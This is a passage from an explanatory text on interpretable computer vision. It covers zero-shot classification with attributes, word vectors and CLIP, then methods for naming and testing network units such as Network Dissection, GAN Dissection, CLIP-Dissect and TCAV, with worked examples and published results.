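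where $\theta(x)$ is a list of image features and $\varphi(y)$ is the class's row of the table. The product $\theta(x)^{\top} W$ contains one number per attribute, so ALE still computes attribute scores for the image and checks how well they fit each row. Training changes only $W$, in small steps:

1. Pick a training photograph $x$ and its class $y$.
2. Draw wrong classes at random until one of them, $\bar{y}$, comes too close to the right one, meaning that $1 + F(x, \bar{y}) - F(x, y) > 0$.
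3. Replace $W$ with $W + \eta\beta\, \theta(x)\,[\varphi(y) - \varphi(\bar{y})]^{\top}$.

The step size $\eta$ is fixed, while $\beta$ depends on how many draws step 2 took. If the first draw gives such a class, there are probably many of them, which would mean that the right class ranks low and $W$ needs a larger change. With forty training classes, $\beta$ is about 4.25 after one draw and 1.83 after thirteen.

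Suppose a photograph shows a horse and the wrong class is tiger. The horse's row has ones for "hooved" and "furry", and the tiger's has ones for "striped", "has paws" and "furry".

| | striped | hooved | has paws | furry | Horse | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| After the step | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The horse's lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The score for "furry" stays the same because both animals are furry. ALE learns an attribute only to the extent that it separates one training class from another.

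Akata and colleagues compared the two methods on the ten unseen animals and on fifty unseen bird species:

| | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| DAP | 41.0% | 12.3% |
| ALE with yes-or-no attributes | 44.8% | 22.8% |
| ALE with graded attributes | 48.5% | 26.9% |

Graded values, like those in Osherson's table, account for about half of ALE's advantage over DAP on the animals and a smaller share on the birds. Akata and colleagues count the ability to use them as a strength of ALE, since DAP has no simple way to do so.

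They also checked whether the attribute scores were still readable by measuring how often an image with an attribute scored higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Both methods reached 72.7 per cent on the animals. On the birds, DAP reached 64.8 per cent and ALE only 59.4, although ALE identified more than twice as many birds correctly. Better class predictions therefore did not require better attribute predictions.

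### Word vectors in place of attributes

Later in 2013, *DeViSE* (Frome, Corrado and colleagues) replaced the attribute row $\varphi(y)$ with a vector computed from text, so nobody had to fill in a row for each new class.

DeViSE trained a skip-gram model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. This simple network learns a vector for each term by predicting the terms around it, so terms that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of "tiger shark" were other sharks, such as "bull shark" and "blacktip shark", and those of "car" included "sports car" and "automobile".

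Differences between word vectors can also carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In an idealised version with two coordinates, royal and female, king is (1, 0), man is (0, 0) and woman is (0, 1), so the result is (1, 1), a female royal. Real word vectors are less exact than this example suggests. The usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers, and without this rule the nearest word is often "king" itself.

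Real word vectors do not have a coordinate for "royal" or "female". Training depends only on products between vectors, and these stay the same if every vector is rotated by the same rotation $R$:

$$(Ru)^{\top}(Rv) = u^{\top}R^{\top}Rv = u^{\top}v.$$

Rotating all the word vectors together changes their coordinates but not how well they fit the text, so a single coordinate has no fixed meaning. In an attribute table, a user can find the "striped" column and change the zebra's value from one to zero, but a word vector for "zebra" has no such entry to read or correct.

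Word vectors also mix what an animal looks like with everything else people write about it. Articles on zebras and giraffes both mention Africa, herds and lions, so the two vectors may be close together even though the animals look quite different.

### What DeViSE could recognise

For the images, Frome and colleagues started with the kind of network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They removed its final layer, which chooses among 1,000 classes, and added a matrix $M$ that converts the network's 4,096 outputs $v$ into a vector of the same length as the word vectors. For an image whose correct label has the word vector $t_{\text{label}}$, training minimises

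$$\sum_{j \neq \text{label}} \max\left[0,\; 0.1 - t_{\text{label}} M v + t_j M v\right].$$

The product $t M v$ is the score from ALE in different notation. If a shark photograph scores 0.50 for "tiger shark" and 0.45 for "submarine", the second score adds 0.05 to the loss. A score of 0.10 for "piano" adds nothing. Frome and colleagues also tried minimising the distance between the image's vector and the right word's vector, but accuracy was only about half as high. They suspect this is because the distance to the right word doesn't show whether a wrong word is even closer.

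DeViSE was right 54.9 per cent of the time on the 1,000 classes it was trained on, compared with 55.6 per cent for the original network, so using word vectors reduced accuracy only slightly. The harder test used images from classes with no training photographs.

| Labels to choose from | First guess right | Right label in first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,589 new labels, close to the training classes | 6.0% | 36.4% |
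| The same, plus the 1,000 training labels | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| All 20,841 new labels | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| The same, plus the 1,000 training labels | 0.3% | 5.3% |

Guessing among 1,589 labels would succeed about 0.06 per cent of the time, so 6 per cent is about 100 times the chance rate, though still too low for a useful classifier. The second row is more worrying because the model was biased towards labels it had trained on, and adding them to the list eliminated most of its correct first guesses.

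The model's mistakes were often sensible, such as confusing one kind of lens with another. To measure this, Frome and colleagues calculated what share of its twenty best guesses for a familiar class were close to the right label in ImageNet's hierarchy. The share was 0.341 for DeViSE, 0.319 for the original network and 0.248 for a version with random vectors in place of word vectors. The random version had the same architecture as DeViSE, so the improvement must come from the content of the word vectors.

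DeViSE and ALE used different images and training as well as different class vectors. Akata and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison by changing only the class vectors, $\varphi(y)$. Accuracy on the unseen animals was 48.5 per cent with attributes, 40.4 with positions in WordNet (a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy) and 32.5 with word vectors. On the birds, the figures were 26.9, 18.5 and 16.8. They did not find this ranking surprising, since experts had supplied the attributes and the hierarchy, while the word vectors came from unlabelled text.

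The choice of class vectors mattered much less once every class had plenty of photographs. With training images of all fifty animals, random vectors reached 56.1 per cent and attributes 52.5 per cent.

### Unseen classes that the network had already seen

By 2017 researchers had published many zero-shot methods, and most reported an improvement over the previous one. Xian and colleagues tested ten of the methods under the same conditions and found that many published results were not comparable. For example, some results for the SUN scenes came from a test with 10 classes, and others from the standard test with 72. One method, ESZSL, scored 64.3 per cent on the 10-class test and 57.3 per cent on the standard one.

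A more serious problem was that most researchers computed image features with a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, which included six of the ten "unseen" animals: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. The network had already learned from hundreds of labelled leopards, for example, even though the zero-shot method was given none. Seven of the twelve aYahoo test classes were also among the 1,000.

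Xian and colleagues therefore chose new test classes that are not among the 1,000 pretraining classes. On the animals, ALE's accuracy fell from 78.6 to 59.9 per cent, and that of DeViSE's training method fell from 72.9 to 54.2. Two other results suggest that the overlap had raised the earlier scores, though the new test animals might also be harder to recognise. All methods had done better on the overlapping classes than on the others, and results hardly changed on the birds, where only one of the fifty test species, the indigo bunting, had been in the pretraining data.

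The new test classes also changed how the methods ranked. SYNC, which builds a classifier for a new class by combining others, ranked first overall on the old splits, and ALE ranked first on the new ones. On the Pascal and Yahoo objects, SYNC's accuracy dropped from 39.7 per cent to 23.9. The top three methods on the new splits, ALE, DeViSE and SJE, all use the score $\theta(x)^{\top} W \varphi(y)$ but train $W$ differently. DAP was among the bottom three.

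In a longer version of the study, Xian and colleagues also replaced the animal photographs, which had no public licence. The new dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), has 37,322 freely licensed photographs of the same 50 animals and keeps the same 85 attributes. Methods trained on one set of photographs worked about equally well on the other.

### Choosing among familiar and new classes

The usual zero-shot test offers only the ten new animals as answers. Generalised zero-shot evaluation lets the program choose among all fifty animals and measures its accuracy on familiar and new animals separately. Xian and colleagues combine the two figures with the harmonic mean:

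$$H = \frac{2 \times \text{acc}_{\text{seen}} \times \text{acc}_{\text{unseen}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{seen}} + \text{acc}_{\text{unseen}}}.$$

A program that recognises 80 per cent of familiar animals and 10 per cent of new ones has a harmonic mean of 2 × 80 × 10 / 90 = 17.8 per cent. Its ordinary average is 45 per cent, the same as for a program that recognises 45 per cent of each group. The harmonic mean is zero if either accuracy is zero.

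On AWA2, the results were as follows:

| Method | New animals, ten choices | New animals, fifty choices | Familiar animals, fifty choices | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 46.1% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| GFZSL | 63.8% | 2.5% | 80.1% | 4.8% |
| SYNC | 46.6% | 10.0% | 90.5% | 18.0% |
| ALE | 62.5% | 14.0% | 81.8% | 23.9% |
| DeViSE | 59.7% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 27.8% |

(Every method in the table used attributes to describe the classes, including DeViSE, so its row tests the training method without the word vectors.)

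DAP scored 46.1 per cent only because it was choosing among ten animals rather than fifty. GFZSL, which models each class as a bell-shaped distribution of image features, scored highest with ten animals but nearly lowest with fifty. With fifty, even DeViSE mislabelled more than four in five of the new animals.

All of these methods learn only from familiar classes. Training teaches them to rank one familiar animal above another, but never an unfamiliar animal above a familiar one. They therefore tend to give a photograph of a new animal a high score for whichever familiar animal it resembles. One partial remedy is to decide first whether the animal is new. Adding this step to another method, CMT, raised its harmonic mean from 1.0 to 15.9 per cent.

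ImageNet has no attributes for most of its classes, so Xian and colleagues used word vectors there. When the methods had to choose among all 20,000 or so classes outside the training set, each was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Learning from captions with CLIP

ALE and DeViSE both took the class vectors as given and learned to match images to them. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns the image and text representations together from images and the text that accompanies them on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, argues that such text is much easier to collect in bulk than labels that several annotators have to agree on. It also notes that learning from text connects the image representation to language, which most methods that learn from images alone do not do.

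CLIP has one network for images and one for text. During training, it receives a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to all the others, which is called a contrastive objective. For the images, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

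where the number $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. A matching term asks, for each caption, which image it belongs to, and the full loss averages the two.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a zebra photograph has similarities of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.3 and 0.2 with the other two. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is $e^5 / (e^5 + e^3 + e^2)$, or about 0.84. Training pushes it towards 1. This is easy if the other captions describe cars and beaches. If one describes a horse, the network needs a feature that distinguishes horses from zebras, such as stripes. Nobody has to name that feature, and it need not have its own coordinate in the vectors.

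To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a horse". CLIP converts the phrases into vectors and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. These phrases, called prompts, represent the classes, as the rows of the animal table did. They can also add context when a class name is ambiguous, such as "crane", which may mean a bird or a machine.

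OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text. Its best version correctly classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test images into 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on those labels.

### A different meaning of "zero-shot"

CLIP's training data almost certainly included many captioned pictures of leopards, so CLIP is zero-shot only in the looser sense that the user supplies no labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* acknowledges this change in meaning and uses "zero-shot" for transfer to new datasets instead of new classes.

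CLIP's ImageNet result would not count as zero-shot by the standard of Xian and colleagues, who rejected test classes that had appeared in pretraining. It does not show that CLIP can recognise an animal from a description alone, which the attribute table was meant to make possible. The result is still impressive, because learning what 1,000 classes look like from untidy web captions is hard and useful.

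Generalised zero-shot tests show the difference. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested both their own method and CLIP on several datasets divided into seen and unseen classes. A small CLIP model recognised 46.8 per cent of the birds from seen species and 48.1 per cent of those from unseen species. For ALE, Xian and colleagues had reported 62.8 and 23.7 per cent on a different division of the same birds. CLIP shows no bias towards the seen species because it was not trained on the labels of either group, and it may have been trained on captioned photographs of both.

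### Larger models and readable scores

Newer and larger models keep the basic design but perform better. On 100 ImageNet classes, Ozdemir and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 69.3 per cent for the small CLIP model, 82.8 for a large one and 88.0 for SigLIP, a successor from Google. SigLIP classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP compares all the pairs in a batch. Such image networks have also become parts of larger systems, such as Google's PaliGemma, which connects SigLIP to a language model that can answer questions about a picture.

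The vectors are no easier to read than those of DeViSE. Ozdemir and colleagues tried to solve this with EZPC, which translates them into named concepts, using phrases that a language model had written. If $v$ is the image's vector, $t$ the vector of a class name and $A$ a matrix with one column per concept, the score for the class is

$$(vA) \cdot (tA) = \sum_{j} (vA)_j\,(tA)_j.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one concept. If "black and white stripes" has a value of 0.4 for the image and 0.5 for "zebra", it adds 0.20 to the zebra's score, which a user can compare with the contribution of "hooves". The columns of $A$ start as CLIP's vectors for the concept phrases. Training adjusts them so that the new class scores match CLIP's, while a penalty keeps the columns near their starting values.

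A weaker penalty gave slightly better accuracy but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations. With Ozdemir and colleagues' chosen settings, the harmonic mean fell from 47.4 to 46.5 per cent on the birds and from 53.0 to 48.1 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two earlier methods for explaining CLIP with concepts fell much further on the birds, to 18.9 and 7.0.

Ozdemir and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to EZPC's score. But EZPC and CLIP sometimes disagree, and in those cases the sum does not explain CLIP's answer. The concept names are also only as reliable as CLIP's link between a phrase and an image. EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, picked out the swapped attribute in fewer than half of the synthetic birds, so a high value for "yellow crown" is weak evidence that the bird in the picture has a yellow crown.

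## Network Dissection: naming the units of trained networks

The systems described so far all begin with a list of concepts supplied by people, a field guide or a language model. From about 2014, researchers also asked whether a network trained only to name objects or scenes learns such concepts without labels for them. The linear classifiers that predicted face attributes from a face-recognition network show only that the information is somewhere in a layer. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, tests whether a single unit (a neuron or convolutional channel) matches a concept that people can name.

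### Attributes and objects that nobody had labelled

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, looked for attributes in AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They used 9,600 images with labels for 25 attributes, such as "furry" and "striped". For each attribute $j$, they fitted weights $w_j$ that minimise

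$$\sum_i \left(w_j \cdot x_i - l_{ij}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu,$$

where $x_i$ lists all of the roughly 660,000 activations for image $i$, and $l_{ij}$ is 1 if the image has the attribute. The limit $\mu$ forces most of the weights to zero. About 1.2 per cent of the activations, or 8,000, were enough to fit the labels almost as well as larger numbers did.

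A new image with the attribute scored higher than one without it 89.0 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 attributes. An earlier method with hand-designed features had reached 80.8 per cent.

Escorcia and colleagues then ablated the selected activations (set them to zero). Object recognition worsened more than when they ablated the same number of random activations from each layer, in some cases by over 20 percentage points. Ablating the activations for "black", "brown" and "furry" harmed recognition most for classes such as the indri (a lemur) and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and did not harm it for bathtubs and chains.

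This suggests that the network uses the attributes, but some of the selected activations came from the final layer, which holds the class scores. A high score for "retriever" is a good predictor of "furry", and Indirect Attribute Prediction infers attributes from classes in much the same way. If the ablation removed such scores, accuracy on retrievers would have fallen even if the network had learned nothing about fur.

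Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked at single units instead in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture, one trained on 1,000 kinds of object and the other on 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. The scene network was trained without object labels.

For each unit, Mechanical Turk workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the relevant regions. They named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. A unit's precision is the share of images that did fit, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp. Although 115 of that layer's 256 units did not detect objects, the scene network had more object units than the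 object network.

The units mostly detected objects that were useful for recognising scenes. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). In another test, Zhou and colleagues removed as much of each image as they could without changing the network's classification. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedroom images.

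### How Network Dissection names a unit

Asking people to look at 60 images for every unit is slow, and newer networks have many more units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming with a dataset called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

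The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$, a coarse grid of values. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the grid is 13 × 13.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's values exceed, counting every grid position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
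4. Compare this mask with the label mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

5. If the highest score is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and they overlap on 50. The union has 400 + 600 − 50 = 950 pixels, so the score is 50/950, or about 0.053, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. Yet only 12.5 per cent of the mask lies on lamps, and the mask misses more than 90 per cent of the lamp pixels. The unit would still count as a lamp detector if the overlap were only 39 pixels.

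The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low partly because each unit's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If lamps covered 5 per cent of the pixels, even a mask that lay entirely on lamps would score only 0.5/5 = 0.1. By the same arithmetic, a unit can hardly reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than about 12.5 per cent of the pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks.

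The activation threshold in step 2 has a larger effect on the names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best match for both was "brown". A unit's name therefore describes its strongest responses, and its weaker responses may follow a different pattern.

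People checked the automatic names for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that other people accepted. For these units, raters found that 71 per cent of the automatic names fit, compared with 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Some disagreements were over what to call the same pattern. For example, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

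### The rotation experiment

The individual coordinates of DeViSE's word vectors have no fixed meaning, and the same could be true of a network's units. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, naming individual units would make little sense, because any other direction in the activation space could be named just as well.

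Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and replaced the layer's output $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each of the 256 new values is a weighted mixture of all the old ones. If $g$ is the rest of the network, a modified version can undo the rotation before it continues:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

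The rotated network thus gives the same answer as the original for every image. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent after the rotation, and partial rotations reduced it gradually. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

An example with two units shows why mixing can do this. Suppose one unit responds only to wheels and another only to grass, each with an activation of 10. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns one of them into their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is about 7.1 on both wheels and grass. If wheels and grass cover equal areas and the rotated unit's mask covers both, that unit's IoU with "wheel" is at most 0.5, whereas the original wheel unit could reach 1.

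Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and ten times on an object network, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. After they retrained the upper layers, accuracy on scenes was 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it.

The experiment is good evidence that individual units match nameable concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. One likely reason is that AlexNet sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit, which gives individual units a role in the computation that the coordinates of word vectors lack. The experiment also shows that two networks can be equally accurate while one has far fewer nameable units, so accuracy doesn't indicate how interpretable a network is in this sense.

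However, the experiment compared units only with random directions. A direction chosen to fit a particular concept might match it better than any unit does. TCAV, introduced soon afterwards, uses such directions to represent concepts.

### Comparing networks and training methods

Because the score is computed automatically, Bau and colleagues could compare many networks by counting the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit. Colours and textures were most common in the early layers, while objects and parts were most common in the later ones. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes produced more concepts than training on objects.

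Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count favours layers with many units. When they divided by the number of units, VGG came first. They prefer the plain count because it measures how varied the concepts are, but ranking networks this way does not prove that a typical ResNet unit is easier to name.

The training task also affected which kinds of units a network developed. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture units but few object units. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour units, as expected, since its input contains no colour. Networks seem to develop units for the concepts that help with their task.

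Changes to the training procedure had little effect on AlexNet's accuracy, but some of them changed the units considerably:

| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy on scenes | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained three more times | 50.0% | about as many each time |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | more textures, fewer objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | far fewer |

Dropout switches off random units during training. Batch normalisation speeds up training by rescaling the activations at each layer. Bau and colleagues suspect that it also helps the network rotate its representation as it learns, with the same effect as their random rotations.

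Zhou and colleagues also retrained the object network on scenes and tracked what its units detected. Of the 256 units, 139 kept the same concept. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units changed to horses and cows. Most of the units that changed still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour. "White dog" was evidently an incomplete description of the first unit, since whatever it measured was also useful for recognising waterfalls.

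### From matching a label to representing a concept

A unit named "lamp" may not represent lamps in any sense beyond its activations overlapping with regions labeled "lamp". Names are also limited to Broden's labels. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets no name because Broden has no label for it, and a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to get that name. A network may therefore have few named units because Broden's labels don't match what its units detect.

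A unit can also respond to several things. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets, but Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching label for each. Conversely, a property may be spread across many units. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) examines a face-recognition network in which the same units carry information about identity, gender and viewpoint. Gender and viewpoint affect each unit only weakly, so predicting them accurately takes a group of units. Network Dissection would find no gender unit in this network, even though its units together encode gender.

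Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to the word "detector". They looked at AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet images it had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 strongest responses were to Monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75 per cent rule of the 2014 work. But its activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images. With a threshold high enough to exclude almost all other images, the unit detected only 5 per cent of the Monarchs. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, over 99 per cent of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs.

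The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Monarchs are so rare in the collection. If a detector found all of them and responded to just 5 per cent of the other images, about 97 per cent of its responses would still be wrong. The missed butterflies are better evidence, since a Monarch detector should not miss one Monarch in seventeen.

Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. Buses made up less than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, and one unit's top 60 included no buses. The test used ImageNet's class labels, so it may have counted an image of a street with a bus in the background as an error. Even so, the images that most strongly activate a real bus detector should include some whose subject is a bus.

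*Salient ImageNet* (2021) reports a more favourable result. For each unit, it used the 65 images, out of about 1,300, that activated the unit most. In 95 per cent of cases, most of the workers agreed that the highlighted regions showed the same visual attribute across these images. This is compatible with the findings of Gale and colleagues, because a unit can be consistent in its strongest 5 per cent of responses and unreliable below that.

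### Does the network use the unit?

Even a perfect match between a unit and a concept would not show that the unit affects the output. In some networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's units, and the weights show which units matter. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) reports that units for sofas, tables and fireplaces were important for "living room". Zhou and colleagues used the same idea to explain why a classifier mislabelled a picture of gardening as "cutting vegetables". A table unit had responded to the ground.

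These contributions are exact, but the sum includes all of a unit's activations, while its name is based only on the top 0.5 per cent. As with the weak responses in Object Bank, part of a "table" unit's contribution may be unrelated to tables.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested the causal effect of units directly by switching them on and off. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers, so the effect of a unit is visible in the picture. A second network labelled the objects in each generated picture, so nobody had to label them by hand. In a GAN that generated dining rooms, one unit matched tables of different colours, shapes and materials with an IoU of 0.34, far above the threshold of 0.04 used in Network Dissection.

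To find out whether a set of units $U$ produces trees, Bau and colleagues generated each picture twice, once with the units forced to zero ($x_a$) and once with them forced to a high constant value ($x_i$). The average causal effect is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the object $c$. If trees cover 30 per cent of the pixels with the units on and 5 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.25. (Bau and colleagues then divide by the object's usual share of the pixels, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.)

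Objects usually depended on more than one unit. Testing every set of units would take too long, so Bau and colleagues gave each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1, and adjusted these values to make the effect large while using few units. In a generator of church pictures, removing more and more of the tree units made the trees disappear while the buildings remained. Switching these units on elsewhere added trees that suited their surroundings. Removing the units responsible for visible flaws made the pictures more realistic.

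This answers the objection about cause only for sets of units in these generators. Showing that the lamp units in a scene classifier affect its predictions would require a similar experiment on the classifier, with better controls than Escorcia and colleagues had.

### Names from an open vocabulary

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, dealt with the limited vocabulary by replacing Broden's pixel labels with CLIP. Their method needs a set of images without labels and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English:

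1. CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every word.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records each unit's average activation for each image.
3. The unit gets the word whose similarities best match its activations across the images.

Suppose a unit's activations are 9 for a picture of a cot, 1 for an oven and 0 for a beach. If CLIP's similarities to "nursery" are 0.30, 0.17 and 0.15, and those to "kitchen" are 0.18, 0.31 and 0.14, then "nursery" is the better match. Cosine similarity worked poorly for this matching, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit, so Oikarinen and Weng used a rule based mainly on the images that activate it most.

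CLIP-Dissect was tested on the output units of a scene network, where the correct name for each unit is the name of its class. For the 267 classes whose names are in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05 per cent of the units and Network Dissection for 43.82 per cent, with the same images and vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect could also give hidden units names such as "graduating". Its descriptions were a good match for an average of 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen units.

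Output units are an easy case because each is trained to respond to one named class, while hidden units may have no such name. CLIP-Dissect also averages each activation map over the whole image, so it loses the location information that Network Dissection gets from pixel labels. A unit that responds to pillows could therefore be named "bedroom". Any errors in how CLIP matches words to images also carry over to the names. Later researchers extended automatic naming to the neurons of language models, using another language model to write the descriptions.

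## TCAV: testing a trained network with user-defined concepts

Network Dissection is limited to single units and to the concepts in its dataset. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; published 2018) proposed a method without these limits, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept with example images, and TCAV measures whether a small step along the concept's vector would raise the score of a class such as "zebra".

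### What saliency maps leave out

Saliency maps were a popular way to explain an image classifier. They highlight the pixels where a slight change would most affect the class score. Kim and colleagues objected that each map describes only one picture, so a person has to study many maps to conclude anything about a class. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the user still doesn't know how much ears matter for "cat" in general. The user also can't ask about a particular concept. A map that highlights the side of a fire engine doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

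Kim and colleagues also cited evidence that the maps could be misleading. In one experiment, networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of a trained network. In another, a meaningless change to the input data, such as shifting its mean, altered some maps significantly.

TCAV was designed to give one number for a whole class, accept any concept the user can illustrate, and work on an existing network without retraining. The last requirement mattered because many users already have an accurate model and don't want to replace it with an inherently interpretable one.

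### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images. Neither has to come from the network's training data.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations $f(x)$ of the two sets at a chosen layer. The concept vector $v$, here called a concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the striped images and has length 1.
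3. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along $v$. If $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the zebra score, this directional derivative is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

4. Count the photographs for which $S$ is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

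For example, take a layer with two activations, a concept vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient $\nabla h$ | $S = \nabla h \cdot v$ |
|---|---|---|
| first | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| second | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |
| third | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| fourth | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the second value were −10, although the average effect of stripes would then be strongly negative. Kim and colleagues chose a score based on signs because it is easy to interpret, and noted that another measure could take the size of $S$ into account. Ignoring size can produce extreme scores even when the effect is weak. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a final weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

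Training a classifier on any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new set of random images each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, the value expected if the vector were meaningless. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Later users often compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random images alone.

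A concept can pass the test without being important. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so even this small difference passes. Repeated training also cannot reveal that the example images consistently share something other than the intended concept.

Related concepts often have similar vectors. To separate them, the user can replace the random images with examples of the related concepts, for instance by training the classifier to distinguish striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues call this relative TCAV and used it in many of their experiments.

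### Biases in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers. Some results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

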